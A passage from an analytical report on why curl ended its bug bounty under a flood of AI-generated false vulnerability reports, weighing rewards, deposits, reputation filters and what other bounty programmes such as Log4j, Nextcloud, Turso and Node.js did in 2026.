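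A penalty for bad reports could remove the incentive to submit them. In the example, someone whose time is worth $20 an hour and who spends ten minutes on a report makes an average profit of $1.67. A penalty worth about $1.70 for each failed report would eliminate that profit.

Stenberg argued that HackerOne's penalty of five reputation points was almost no threat to new users, because they could open another account the following week. He called bans "rather toothless" for the same reason, and thought so many people sent false reports that banning one made no difference.

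Even established researchers may not value the points much. Bug hunters surveyed before the flood of AI reports rated reputation as the second least important benefit of taking part in bounties (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*). But some of the hunters interviewed for the same paper said that programmes did not take people seriously without it. Reputation can therefore matter much more to someone who plans to stay than to someone who plans to abandon the account.

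HackerOne now requires people to verify their identity before they report to a programme that pays, according to its *Restricted from Submissions*. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but it does not limit the number of first-time reporters.

### Other projects paid too

Cash rewards and reports that take little effort to produce do not fully explain the flood at curl, because other open-source projects with bounties did not have one. Stenberg asked HackerOne for a comparison and published it in the closing announcement on daniel.haxx.se. Over the previous four quarters, reports to curl had risen sharply, while other open-source programmes that paid bounties had seen no meaningful increase, and most had stayed flat or declined slightly. They included the programming language Ruby, the web framework Rails, and Node, which runs JavaScript outside the browser.

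This is the best evidence against a simple version of the incentive argument, but it has some gaps. HackerOne counted reports without judging their quality, so a project's total could have stayed the same while bad reports replaced good ones. Something like this may have happened at Node.js. The project's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) describes a significant increase in low-quality reports, which over the holidays exceeded the number it could handle. The worst of that increase may also have come too late to appear in HackerOne's figures.

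Stenberg still suspected that the money was a big part of the explanation, but he left the exact reason to "further speculation and research". Several things could have made curl a more attractive target, though nobody has tested any of them:

- **Fame.** Stenberg told Holterhoff that people want credit for a CVE in curl on their CVs. However, Ruby, Node and Rails are also well known.
- **The C language.** Chatbots have a ready-made story about C programs, in which a careless use of strcpy leads to a buffer overflow, and many of the false reports to curl repeated it. But the standard version of Ruby is also written in C, and Ruby's programme had no such rise.
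- **Open disclosure.** For about a year before the closure, the curl team had published every report it received, including the bad ones. Newcomers could copy their style, and anyone could read the team's replies.

Another possible motive for sending false reports is to get training data for AI. Bugcrowd linked some of the accounts behind its own flood of reports to security firms, which appeared to be sending vague reports from several accounts and using the platform's decisions to train AI systems to tell valid findings from invalid ones. There is no evidence that anyone did this to curl, but it would have suited the purpose well because its team usually answered within an hour and explained its decisions in public.

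The comparison does not rule out the bounty as a cause, because the reward may have mattered only in combination with something else about curl. But it does mean Stenberg could not be sure that ending the rewards would stop the false reports.

### People who believed the chatbot

The calculation uses the sender's own estimate of the chance of payment. The true chance for pure slop was close to zero, so a sender who knew the odds would not have spent even ten minutes on a report. But Stenberg had noticed that many senders sincerely believed what the chatbot told them.

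The table compares three invented people. The luck seeker and the believer each spend ten minutes with a chatbot and value their time at $20 an hour, but the luck seeker expects a 1 per cent chance of success and the believer expects 50 per cent. The researcher spends four hours on a report, values that time at $50 an hour, and also expects a 50 per cent chance. The last column adds a $10 deposit, which the sender loses if the report is worthless but gets back after an honest mistake.

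| Sender | Expected profit, $500 reward | No reward | $500 reward and $10 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck seeker | $2 | –$3 | –$8 |
| Believer | $247 | –$3 | $242 |
| Researcher | $50 | –$200 | $50 |

Without a reward, none of the three has a financial reason to report. But a believer who wants to help, or wants credit for a CVE, may still send the report because it takes only ten minutes. The researcher would give up much more time by working unpaid. On these figures, the deposit looks like the better remedy because it deters the luck seeker without deterring the researcher. It hardly affects the believer, at least until they have lost a few deposits.

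### What rewards do to the supply of good reports

In July 2024, Google raised its maximum bug bounty reward for the flaws with the widest impact from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the months before and after. Vulnerabilities from reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. About as many people reported for the first time each month as before, but a small group of them were far more productive than earlier newcomers.

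Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing researchers into professionals, who treat bug hunting as a major source of income, and incidental researchers, who find a bug while doing something else. Incidental researchers need some payment to make writing a report worthwhile, but they hardly respond to a larger one. Professionals do respond to larger payments, and they can move between programmes.

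These results are awkward for curl. Google roughly tripled its top reward without attracting a crowd of new luck seekers, and if larger rewards attract professionals in particular, ending rewards may drive them away first. However, the main comparison covers only 2023 and 2024, partly because the researchers wanted to avoid the later spread of AI tools. Google was also raising its rewards, and people may react differently when a small project stops paying altogether.

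An earlier, more reassuring study by Sridhar and Ng examined more than 3,800 months of data from programmes on HackerOne, according to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026). They found that larger rewards typically brought in few extra valid reports, and concluded that researchers worked mainly for other reasons. Google's figures are partly consistent with this. Its average payment for vulnerabilities rated high or critical rose by 230 per cent, but the number of them rose by only 55 per cent. The strong response was among the very best reports, and curl received few of those because HIGH flaws were so rare.

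### Filters that keep the reward

Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told The Stack that there were ways to reduce AI-generated reports without ending bounties. He added that open-source projects might find these methods harder to use because of their open principles and limited resources.

Programmes on HackerOne can require a minimum Signal, a reputation score based on a researcher's past reports. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* describes a threshold above 3.0 as very restrictive, since only a minority of active researchers reach it. Researchers below the threshold can still send three trial reports, after which they may have to wait up to 90 days before sending more.

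This would probably have kept out some, but not all, of curl's worst reporters. The people who sent the WebSocket and HTTP/3 reports seemed to have decent records on HackerOne. A strict threshold also shuts out good newcomers, like the productive group who joined Google's programme. A reader of Stenberg's July 2025 post suggested letting established researchers vouch for people without a reputation, as long as they didn't vouch for strangers.

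Rate limits are gentler. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* describes a limit that rises and falls with a researcher's recent performance. Immunefi allows new researchers one report a day until they have earned a payment. Such limits work well against one account that sends dozens of reports. They would have helped curl less, because Stenberg saw a seemingly endless supply of different senders, each of whom could still send a first bad report.

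A programme can also refuse to read any report without a working reproducer, as Bugcrowd recommends and GitHub now asks of people who report to its own bounty. A false report then takes more work to produce and less work to check. A test would have shown that the crash in the HTTP/3 report was invented. Ideally, a computer would run the reproducer first, and maintainers would see only reports whose reproducer had a visible effect.

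Research on ordinary bug reports gives this idea some support. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 reports to 101 open-source projects from January 2024 to September 2026. When people used AI to help reproduce a bug, the odds that maintainers confirmed it were 2.25 times as high. Using AI to write the report made no such difference. But maintainers rejected about 24 per cent of AI-written reproducers, compared with 5 per cent of the others, so a programme cannot treat a reproducer alone as proof of a bug.

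A working reproducer may not prove that a bug is a vulnerability either. The "CRLF injection" that filled curl's queue around the new year of 2026 was easy to demonstrate, but the team still had to explain why it was not a vulnerability. Demanding proof can also block a real report. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian had its reports of leaked private keys closed because it would not prove the danger by using the keys, which would have amounted to an attack.

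The extra effort has also shrunk. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that producing a good reproducer used to be really complicated for reporters and was now "just a prompt or two". He welcomed this, because reports to curl now often came with good ones. Requiring a reproducer may therefore still help maintainers check a claim, but it no longer does much to make people hesitate before sending a report.

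### The argument over an entry fee

Many people told Stenberg that curl should charge a small fee for each report. He had earlier worried that this would seem hostile, and he gave three practical objections in the closing announcement on daniel.haxx.se. Taking payments from around the world is complicated and creates continuing work. Refunds, disputed card payments and complaints would add to that work. A fee would also stop some people from reporting, including some with real findings. He thought simply dropping the bounty was better, but added that curl might still have to charge later.

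The best reply is to make the fee refundable. One reader of his July post argued that people who had reproduced their bug could safely pay a small fee, because they would get it back along with the bounty. People who had trusted a chatbot would lose the money and learn not to do it again, so a deposit would also work against believers, though only after their first few reports.

A bounty platform could collect deposits from reporters on behalf of its projects, though neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for this in 2025. Cantina, another platform, already lets programmes require deposits, and gives $10 and $100 as examples. It refunds the deposit if the finding is valid or if the programme rejects it for an ordinary reason, such as being outside the bounty's scope. It keeps the deposit if the finding is "low-effort or AI-generated".

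Cantina's instructions also suggest that Stenberg was right about the work involved in handling deposits. The company has already replaced its first deposit system. Users must contact support when a payment fails, and staff have to manually recover money sent by the wrong route.

Even a refundable deposit can exclude people who lack the money or a way to send it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling floods of easily produced AI submissions, points out that people's wealth differs by orders of magnitude, while their available time does not. A $10 deposit might stop a student in a poor country but would be trivial for a company sending reports automatically, and reducing it to an amount the student could afford would not deter the company.

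The maintainers would also have to decide who loses the deposit. To spare honest researchers, they would need to tell an honest mistake from a lazy one, and checking for AI use no longer helps with that. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, that AI had played some part in every one, and that such reports were typically accurate. The team would have to judge each reporter's effort or good faith instead. Some reporters already argued with the team over a few reputation points, and they would presumably argue harder over $100.

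### What barriers cost

All these filters also put off some good researchers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, by Oyama and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to work out when the filters are still worth using. It treats deposits, caps, identity checks and required proofs as a single extra burden on researchers. Attackers don't use bounty platforms, so they don't face this burden. In the model, researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. If the burden rises, some researchers leave and attackers win more often, so the software maker suffers more damage but has fewer reports to process.

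In the main example, the barrier's extra cost reduces the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The software maker gains from the barrier only if reports cost enough to process, and otherwise loses. The break-even processing cost rises with the damage a successful attack would do. If the damage is a little over three times as great, the break-even cost is about four times as high.

curl is hard to place in this model. The damage from a serious flaw in thirty billion installations could be enormous, which argues against putting researchers off, but users would suffer most of it rather than the project. The team also had a heavy burden of reports. Most importantly, the model contains no worthless reports, as Oyama and colleagues acknowledge, so it leaves out the main benefit that a fee or filter would have brought to curl.

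They also consider a software maker that adjusts its reward whenever the rules change. In their main example, the maker never gains from a barrier, because paying less is a simpler way to reduce the number of reports. If reports are expensive enough to process, its best choice is a reward so low that no researcher takes part. This agrees with Stenberg's view that dropping the bounty was better than charging a fee.

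The model has an exception when researchers would take part even for no reward. The software maker then cannot reduce their number any further by cutting the reward, so a barrier can become worthwhile again. curl came close to this position in 2026, when large numbers of reports kept arriving after the rewards ended.

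## How maintainers, researchers and HackerOne responded

Joshua Rogers, whose AI-assisted scans had led to many fixes in curl the previous autumn, told Elektroniktidningen in January that ending the bounty was a good move, that he "would have pulled the plug long ago", and that other projects should consider doing the same.

He did not expect curl to lose many good reports. People look for vulnerabilities in curl for the fame, he said, and even the top reward of $10,000 was not much for someone capable of finding a critical flaw. A report is worth the same to curl wherever its sender lives, but he pointed out that a sum that buys lunch in Sweden can be a lot of money in a poor country. To find a ten-minute report worth sending, someone who values their time at $2 an hour needs only a tenth of the chance of a reward that someone who values it at $20 an hour needs.

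Rogers gave no figures on where curl's bad reports came from. His argument also applies to good researchers in poor countries, who would lose the most when the payments stopped and could least afford to work for fame.

Rogers had submitted reports to bounty programs and had run one for the browser maker Opera for two years. In *My 2025 Bug Bounty Stories* (Rogers, 2025), he wrote that he reported flaws through bounties only because technology companies rarely answered reports sent any other way. GitHub had paid him $500 for showing that a new security warning did not work, then declined to fix it. He thought such payments encouraged bad reports from people for whom $500 was months of pay.

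He made an exception for curl, whose bounty he called "by far the best to deal with", although his own reward from it was publicity. He valued his time at nearly $1,000 a day, so an average curl reward of about $1,220 would have paid for little more than a day of his work. His case is therefore poor evidence of what people who did search curl for money would do.

### What curl stood to lose

AMR (2026), a hacker writing on the blog of HackerOne's competitor Bugcrowd, was much more worried. AMR blamed the closure on lazy people rather than AI, but thought curl had lost one of its best defences. AMR argued that skilled researchers have plenty of other software to examine, and that fewer would choose curl without payment. Its flaws would then accumulate until criminals found them, because criminals can profit from flaws without a bounty. AMR also expected honest researchers to have fewer programmes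 to work for and to face more suspicion about everything they sent.

Bugcrowd sells bounty programmes, so it had an interest in publishing this argument, but curl's own figures support part of it. Harry Sintonen had received 25 of the 69 payouts by October 2024, so curl could have lost more than a third of its paid findings if he had stopped examining it. But his awards came to only about $5,400 a year, hardly enough to live on, so he probably had other reasons to keep examining curl. Stenberg hoped that real reports would keep coming without pay.

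In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one commenter argued that if a machine produced the whole report, the project can run the machine itself and avoid duplicates, copying errors and demands for payment. curl was already working with several AI analysers in this way.

Researchers might also sell the flaws they find. A Hacker News commenter who was arguing against an entry fee said one of the main reasons for a bounty is to encourage people to take flaws to the developers instead. The same concern applies to a project that pays nothing.

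Most curl flaws seem unlikely to be sold. A seller has to find a buyer, arrange payment with someone who has no reason to trust them, and perhaps risk prosecution. Few buyers would bother with a flaw rated LOW. A critical flaw could fetch a good price, but curl's $10,000 would probably not have stopped someone willing to sell it. Rogers made a similar point about cryptocurrency firms that pay at most $10,000 for a flaw that a thief could use to steal $1 million.

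Curl also risked giving up its rewards and still receiving the false reports. At FOSDEM, an audience member told Stenberg that reports to their project had risen by 600 per cent although it had never had a bounty, and asked what it could do instead. He replied that there were many ways to limit reports, but that all of them made it harder for people to report anything.

### Whether curl should have had a bounty

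Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, did not share AMR's regret and said curl should not have had a bounty in the first place. He was interviewed for *Bug bounty isn't dead, but the old model is breaking* (Jackson), a later article by the security company Aikido. He thinks every organisation needs a way for outsiders to report flaws, but that not all of them are ready to pay the public for reports. In his view, the people who check reports had struggled to keep up even before AI, and now "we're doing stupid things faster with more energy".

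Ellis had little to lose by making this criticism, because curl's programme ran on a rival platform. Stenberg told the same interviewer that he had always considered the bounty a success because it encouraged people to scrutinise the code. The share of reports confirmed up to 2024 supports his view. Ellis's judgement fits 2025 much better than earlier years, because far more reports arrived and the team had no extra people to read them.

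Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounties and later worked for HackerOne, criticised the wider industry. In *The Tyranny of Optimization and the Stability of Automated Governments* (Moussouris, 2026), a talk at the security conference BSidesSF, she said organisations were opening "a wider mouth" for things they had "no intestines" to digest. AI tools made this worse by inventing flaws that inexperienced users then reported as real. She used the end of curl's bounty as an example.

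She also discussed FFmpeg, a widely used video program whose developers had received accurate AI-generated reports from Google, but too many to handle. Google had little need for prize money, so ending a bounty would not have solved the problem for a project in FFmpeg's position.

Moussouris argued that gig-economy platforms gain from replacing human workers with automation because it increases their volume and revenue. Rogers had seen a bounty platform put its own interests ahead of a customer's. He recalled a Bugcrowd employee who agreed that a report was completely wrong but advised the company to pay for it anyway, so that the reporter would try harder next time. That would have kept a user active on Bugcrowd at the company's expense. AMR, writing on Bugcrowd's own blog, complained that platforms reward valid reports without considering the burden of false ones.

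### Whether HackerOne could have saved it

HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins thought projects could keep bounties going despite AI if they used the other defences available to them. Stenberg told The Stack, which also interviewed Prins, that bounties had been good for open source but that the number of bad reports was putting the system at risk. He and Prins disagreed over whether curl had the tools to keep a bounty going.

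Stenberg had complained about the tools on curl's mailing list in August 2025. He thought a minimum reputation for reporters was worth trying, but wrote that HackerOne had no such setting and did not "seem too willing to work with us". The team could have accepted reports and immediately closed those from people with low reputations, but he considered this disrespectful and wanted the platform to stop those people before they wrote anything.

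However, HackerOne documents a setting for a minimum reputation score, and Node.js announced in 2026 that it was using one. Perhaps curl did not have access to the setting in August, or perhaps Stenberg had overlooked it, as he had once overlooked the option to ban users.

Another option was to let a platform's staff reject bad reports before they reached the project, as some companies do. Rogers's experience suggests this would have been risky for curl. In 2025 he found three flaws in Next.js, a framework for building websites, each of which let an attacker take down a server with one small request. Vercel, which develops Next.js, told him to report them through HackerOne, where an analyst closed the reports as out of scope. The analyst cited a rule against disrupting Vercel's own service, although the flaws affected servers worldwide.

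A Vercel employee reopened the reports and admitted adding Rogers to the wrong programme. HackerOne's analyst then asked which commands would run Rogers's demonstration, which needed only two commands of two words each. After more correspondence Rogers stopped replying, and he ended his account of the exchange by inviting cash offers for a flaw that could crash any Next.js server. He may have been joking, but the episode suggests that poor handling can push a researcher towards a buyer even when a bounty exists.

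This is only Rogers's account, and an analyst who reads reports for many companies cannot know each program well. Because the curl team knew its own program, its members could recognise a real flaw, but nobody else could easily take over the work.

Some people wanted curl to pay only for reports that included a fix and convincing tests. In the discussion on frontpage, a commenter replied that the maintainers would have to review the fix as well as the report, and could probably write a correct fix sooner themselves. At FOSDEM, Stenberg said that the patches AI tools proposed for the bugs they found were never good.

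### The dispute over ridicule

When the team ended bounty payments, it kept its threat to ridicule people who submit bad reports. The reporter who accused Stenberg of ruining their professional life objected to his language and to his linking to the report on Mastodon.

Stenberg conceded the need for restraint but defended the practice. He doubted that he had ruined anyone's career, since he knew only an alias.

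An alias may protect people less than he assumed. A researcher's reputation on HackerOne is tied to an account, and some people work professionally under an alias. Rogers, for example, reports to Bugcrowd as "loldongs". A client who knew the alias could find Stenberg's post about it. But a person can abandon an alias much more easily than a real name, and nobody else can check what this reporter lost.

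Publishing a bad report, as curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* requires, lets outsiders judge whether the team rejected it fairly. Mocking the sender does not help them do this, so the case for mockery depends on whether it deters other people from sending bad reports.

Commenters on frontpage disagreed about whether shaming would work. Critics argued that, like bans, it would fail against people with throwaway accounts. A defender suspected that many senders were trying to improve their CVs and so would care about being embarrassed.

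Rogers's experience gives the defenders some support, since he was nervous about Stenberg's list of AI slop and checked his first findings before reporting them. A less confident researcher with the same fear might have reported nothing. From February, someone who reported a finding they were unsure about could expect no money and risked public mockery if it was wrong. They could avoid the mockery by following Stenberg's advice to report only what they understood and could reproduce, but then any real problem they noticed and couldn't explain would go unreported.

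## What other bounty programmes did in 2026

Several open-source projects had similar trouble with their bounties that winter. A maintainer of Apache Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record what they do, commented under Stenberg's closing announcement that Log4j's bounty had received 67 reports since July 2024. Half had arrived in the previous two months, and he thought the bounty might close by the end of February.

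### Log4j kept paying

Log4j's bounty stayed open. Its maintainers had good reason to want researchers' attention, because the Log4Shell flaw had exposed a vast number of programs almost at once in December 2021. Closing the bounty would have saved them time but no money, because the rewards are funded from outside. According to YesWeHack's *Apache Log4j*, the bounty's page on a European platform, the German-funded Sovereign Tech Resilience programme pays the rewards, which run from €100 to €10,000.

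They were certainly short of time. *Addressing AI-slop in security reports* (ppkarwasz, 2026) counts 32 reports in the 17 months to November 2025, then 17 in December, 20 in January and 13 in February, a rise from about two a month to about 17. Three of the first 32 led to published vulnerabilities. ppkarwasz described the recent reports as "overwhelmingly AI-generated" and thought perhaps one in twenty identified a real problem, even a minor one.

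The username belongs to Piotr Karwasz, who oversees the Apache Software Foundation's logging projects. He proposed keeping the bounty but quickly sorting reports into "serious" and "questionable" and letting the questionable ones wait, for months if necessary. He planned to spend no more than a fifth of his Log4j time on them. This limits the time lost to false reports, but a real flaw in a badly written report could go unexamined for a long time, a risk Stenberg had been unwilling to take at curl.

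In *Lessons from Log4Shell* (April 2026), Karwasz gave totals of 140 reports and 10 CVEs since July 2024. About 58 of the reports had arrived since the end of February. The team had received 108 of the reports after November, and seven of the CVEs were published in that period, or one for every 15 reports, compared with one for every 11 before. The proportion of reports that led to a CVE therefore fell, though by much less than curl's did in 2025, and some of the later CVEs may have come from earlier reports. In September, Apache Logging Services still listed the assumptions that a report had to meet to earn a reward.

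### Closures over false reports

Nextcloud, which makes software for running a private file-sharing service, stopped paying for bug reports in April 2026. On 13 April, its HackerOne policy still offered up to $10,000. The policy required people to reproduce problems themselves before reporting them and to include screenshots as proof. Nextcloud threatened to close careless AI-generated reports as spam, which would lose the reporter ten reputation points. On 21 April, it announced that it had "discontinued" the rewards. The next day it changed the wording to "temporarily suspended", blamed the large number of illegitimate AI-generated reports, and said it hoped to resume once it had a reliable way to filter them out.

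heise online's *Due to AI* placed the decision in a wider trend of projects giving up on rewards because AI finds vulnerabilities faster and in greater numbers. Nextcloud's own complaint was about quality. In an email posted by ph00lt0, in *Nextcloud stops bug bounty program due to increase of low-effort AI-generated reports*, it told past reporters that generic AI reports were making the good ones hard to find.

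The database company Turso set a stricter entry test than Nextcloud, but that failed too. Turso is rewriting SQLite, a widely used database, and for almost a year it paid $1,000 for any bug that corrupted data. Claimants had to extend Turso's simulator, the program that tests the database, until it demonstrated the corruption. Five people earned the reward, and Turso later hired one of them. Costa writes in *The Wonders of AI* that the maintainers then spent days doing little except closing false claims. The company ended the programme on 12 May 2026.

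Costa's examples show how a demand for proof can fail. One person wrote garbage into the database file by hand and reported that the file was corrupt. Another edited Turso's source code to add a fault, then reported it. An automated system that ran both demonstrations and checked for corruption would have found it, but somebody still had to read the code to see that the reporter had caused the damage. A third report described the ability to run SQL statements as a critical flaw, although this is a normal function of an SQL database.

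Turso also tried vouching, which one of Stenberg's readers had suggested for curl. It automatically closed submissions that seemed to come from bots. This worked until the bots began opening new complaints to ask for human review, and near-identical submissions appeared from other accounts within moments. Costa decided that an open project could not offer money "of any kind", and chose to keep Turso open.

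### Too many real findings

The Internet Bug Bounty, the pooled fund that had paid curl's rewards since 2021, stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million by then, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) attributed the pause to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports, which would make it similar to curl's closure. But HackerOne, which runs the fund, said in its notice that researchers using AI were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, and that the fund was supposed to support both finding and fixing them.

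The fund's rules support this explanation. The fund paid only for published vulnerabilities, so the projects had already dealt with the false reports before it received a claim.

Money may have been another reason. *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* (Lyons, 2026) reports that on 18 May, while the fund was still closed to new claims, HackerOne cut what it paid for old ones.

| Severity | Earlier reward | Reward from 18 May 2026 |
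|---|---|---|
| Low | $597 | $68 |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 |
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 |

A HackerOne spokesperson told Lyons that rewards adjusted automatically to what the sponsors contributed, but did not directly answer a question about AI. One researcher who had waited months for payment on a medium-severity flaw received $297. Jakub Ciolek, who expected about $8,500 for two flaws in Argo CD, a tool for deploying software, was still waiting. He objected that the rules had changed after researchers had done the work, and predicted that serious researchers would count this as a risk or stop taking part. He also thought that bounties were designed to reward discovery when it was scarce, but that most of the work now lay in checking findings and getting them fixed.

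curl would therefore have lost its outside funding eight weeks after it closed its bounty, whatever Stenberg had decided in January. Paying the average award of about $1,220 for 12 vulnerabilities, as many as in 2025, would have cost the project nearly $15,000 a year. Its donations could have covered that, but not indefinitely if the number of real findings kept growing.

Two smaller programmes also struggled to handle valid reports. Keycloak, which manages logins for other applications, opened an EU-sponsored bounty on YesWeHack in January. *Keycloak's Bug Bounty Program on YesWeHack* (Schwartz, 2026), which announced it on the 16th, now carries a notice that the programme is paused while the team sorts through "a lot of good submissions". TYPO3, a system for managing websites, ended rewards for flaws in its extensions in May and later ended all other rewards. TYPO3 (2026) explained that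 it had spent the year's bounty budget and that its security team could not keep up. Many findings were of low to medium severity, and some had been reported by more than one person. Like Stenberg, TYPO3 hoped that ending rewards would reduce the number of reports.

The cryptocurrency Zcash followed curl most closely. ZCG, which gives grants for work on Zcash, said its bounty had helped resolve important problems, but closed it because it saw the start of "the same curve" that Stenberg had described.

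### Node.js had both kinds of trouble

Node.js received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. It responded on 21 January, a week after Stenberg's pull request, by requiring reporters to have a HackerOne Signal of at least 1.0. On 19 February it also ended trial reports for newcomers and told anyone without a record to contact the team through Slack.

The restriction did not reduce the number of reports for long, if at all. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js and other JavaScript projects, reported in its second-quarter security update that the team had received 352 reports in two years, or about 15 a month. In February, after new AI scanning tools appeared, reports rose to 4.6 times their earlier level, and in March there were 65. Most of the people sending them must have had an acceptable record, or the totals would have fallen once newcomers were shut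 out.

In February, the Node.js security lead argued that most reports described bugs worth fixing, but not vulnerabilities under the project's threat model, the document that sets out which attacks Node.js is supposed to withstand (OpenJS Foundation, 2026). The lead also said the reports were so alike that anyone with a capable model could find the same things, and therefore proposed handling security reports in public, with secrecy only in rare cases. The project was still receiving reports of real vulnerabilities, and its January and March security releases fixed 17 of them.

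Node.js stopped paying rewards for an unrelated reason, which was that it had no bounty budget of its own and the Internet Bug Bounty had stopped paying. In *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, the project stressed that the pause was not its decision and that it would reconsider if it found a sponsor.

Node.js is therefore a useful test of what happens when a programme stops paying bounties, and the result was poor. In August, a developer who triages Node.js reports wrote in Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) that they were receiving 20 to 40 reports a week. AI had written almost all of them, there were usually three to five duplicates, and the main task was explaining why something was not a vulnerability. The developer now argues with an AI agent about each report until the agent either writes a long rebuttal to send back or, less often, shows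 that the flaw is real.

### Stricter entry and automated triage

Large companies could afford to keep paying, but most raised the standard of proof or paid less for ordinary findings. In March, Google began to require stronger evidence for some reports to its open-source bounty, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presented this as a ban on AI-generated reports, but the complaint it quoted was about invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw and bugs with little effect on security. Google also lowered many rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser, though it expected to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million of 2025, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

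GitHub split its programme into a public tier and an invitation-only tier. For reports made from 27 July 2026, the public tier pays $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one (GitHub, 2026). Invited researchers get $1,000 for a low-severity flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one. To qualify for the invitation-only tier, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub also set a minimum Signal score for the public tier, but people below it can submit up to four trial reports.

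On the same assumptions as before, someone who sends ten-minute reports on the off chance would make an average profit of $1.67 per report at curl's $500 reward, but lose an average of 83 cents at the lower public reward of $250. The higher tier gives the best researchers more reason to stay. A project like curl would struggle to copy this scheme because it would need money for the higher tier and staff to run it.

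The bounty platforms mostly turned to AI themselves. HackerOne's tool checks whether a report is within a programme's scope, whether it follows the rules and whether it duplicates an earlier one. It then recommends what to do, but a person makes the decision. In April HackerOne also launched h1 Validation, a service that tests whether a reported flaw can be exploited. Bugcrowd advised against rejecting reports merely because they used AI, since detectors make too many mistakes and some of the best research now depends on AI.

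Some customers built their own tools. After a huge increase in AI-generated reports in the first half of 2026, Elastic, which makes search software, created an AI agent to reproduce reported flaws and pass the difficult cases to people. The Node.js team uses a classifier that compares each report with the threat model and past vulnerabilities before a person reads it. The team also stopped accepting reproducers in Python and other languages, which volunteers had been translating into JavaScript before they could begin triage.

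There is little evidence that any of this works, and most of it comes from the organisations that built the tools. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) says complaints from researchers and customers helped make the company's validation more accurate, which implies that the early results were not good enough. The Node.js developer still had a full queue in August. At best, these tools reduce the work of rejecting each report, but they do little to stop people sending them.

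### Where the 76 per cent figure comes from

Several articles about bounties in 2026 mention a 76 per cent year-on-year rise in reports, up to a record month in March 2026, and a steady 25 per cent share of real ones. Both figures come from the press release for h1 Validation, which HackerOne (2026) published on 21 April. They cover the whole HackerOne platform, whose customers include Goldman Sachs and the US Department of Defense, so they cannot be used as figures for open-source projects or for curl. The Financial Times article *‘Never-ending’ AI slop strains corporate hacking reward schemes* repeated them in May.

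HackerOne was also advertising a product for handling too many reports. In the release, it counted findings that were "confirmed exploitable", which the Financial Times reported as legitimate vulnerabilities. The remaining 75 per cent presumably include duplicates and harmless bugs, so not all of them are false.

Wasted work grew even though the share of reports that were confirmed held steady. For every 100 reports a year earlier, 25 were confirmed and 75 were not. After a 76 per cent rise, there would be 176 reports, 44 confirmed and 132 not. Customers would have 19 more real flaws to fix and 57 more reports to read and reject. The real flaws were also somewhat more serious. According to TechIntelPro, the share rated critical or high-severity rose to 32 per cent, from between 26 and 28 per cent in the past.

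Bugcrowd described a sharper increase, telling the Financial Times that the reports it received more than quadrupled over three weeks in March and that most were false. This is compatible with HackerOne's figures, because most reports there were not confirmed either.

The dates suggest that other bounty programmes ran into the same trouble as curl, but later. Reports to curl began to multiply in spring 2025, when HackerOne's comparison showed no such rise at similar projects. Log4j and Node.js were struggling by December, and the commercial platforms by February or March.

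### Did slop fall where rewards continued?

On 22 April 2026, Nextcloud blamed illegitimate AI reports for the suspension of its rewards. The same day, Stenberg published a post under the heading "No more AI slop". Turso gave up its bounty three weeks later. Nextcloud and Turso had both been offering money during the months when false reports to curl disappeared, and people had the same chatbots for all three projects. Better AI models alone therefore cannot have ended slop everywhere, and Stenberg's belief that the money attracted it looks more plausible than it did in January.

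Paying programmes may also have attracted a kind of sender that curl no longer did. Ross McKerchar, head of information security at the security company Sophos, told the Financial Times that experienced developers had automated everything from scanning to submission and were "creating absolute carnage". Such developers have an obvious reason to target programmes that pay. Sophos, which offers bounties of up to $80,000, also found that AI had made the ratio of valid to invalid reports much worse.

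Other cases fit this explanation less well. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, also noticed less slop and more valid reports, though the kernel had not just closed a bounty. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, reported a recent rise in higher-quality AI-assisted reports on its platform, where many customers pay rewards. Log4j kept its rewards too. If Karwasz was right that 5 per cent of the 50 winter reports were real, those reports would account for two or three of the seven later CVEs. The 58 reports that followed would account for the other four or five, a rate of about 8 per cent, but the numbers are far too small to establish an improvement.

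Node.js is the strongest counterexample to the idea that ending rewards is enough to stop bad reports. It stopped paying rewards within two months of curl, yet its triagers were still rejecting most of the reports they received in August. The rejected reports often described real behaviour that the threat model allows, rather than functions that did not exist. Reports of invented flaws may have become rare at Node.js too, whether or not ending rewards was the reason, but reports that misjudged a real bug did not.

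## curl's return to HackerOne and the rise of accurate reports, February to June 2026

The curl project took its security reports on GitHub for less than a month. The team had assumed that GitHub's system would be good enough because so many open-source projects used it, and had not tested it properly first. Within a week Stenberg had started a list of features the team missed, which had 14 entries by the time he sent *[Daniel's week] February 6, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). Six days later, in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), he wrote that curl would move again once the team had weighed its options.

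### What GitHub lacked

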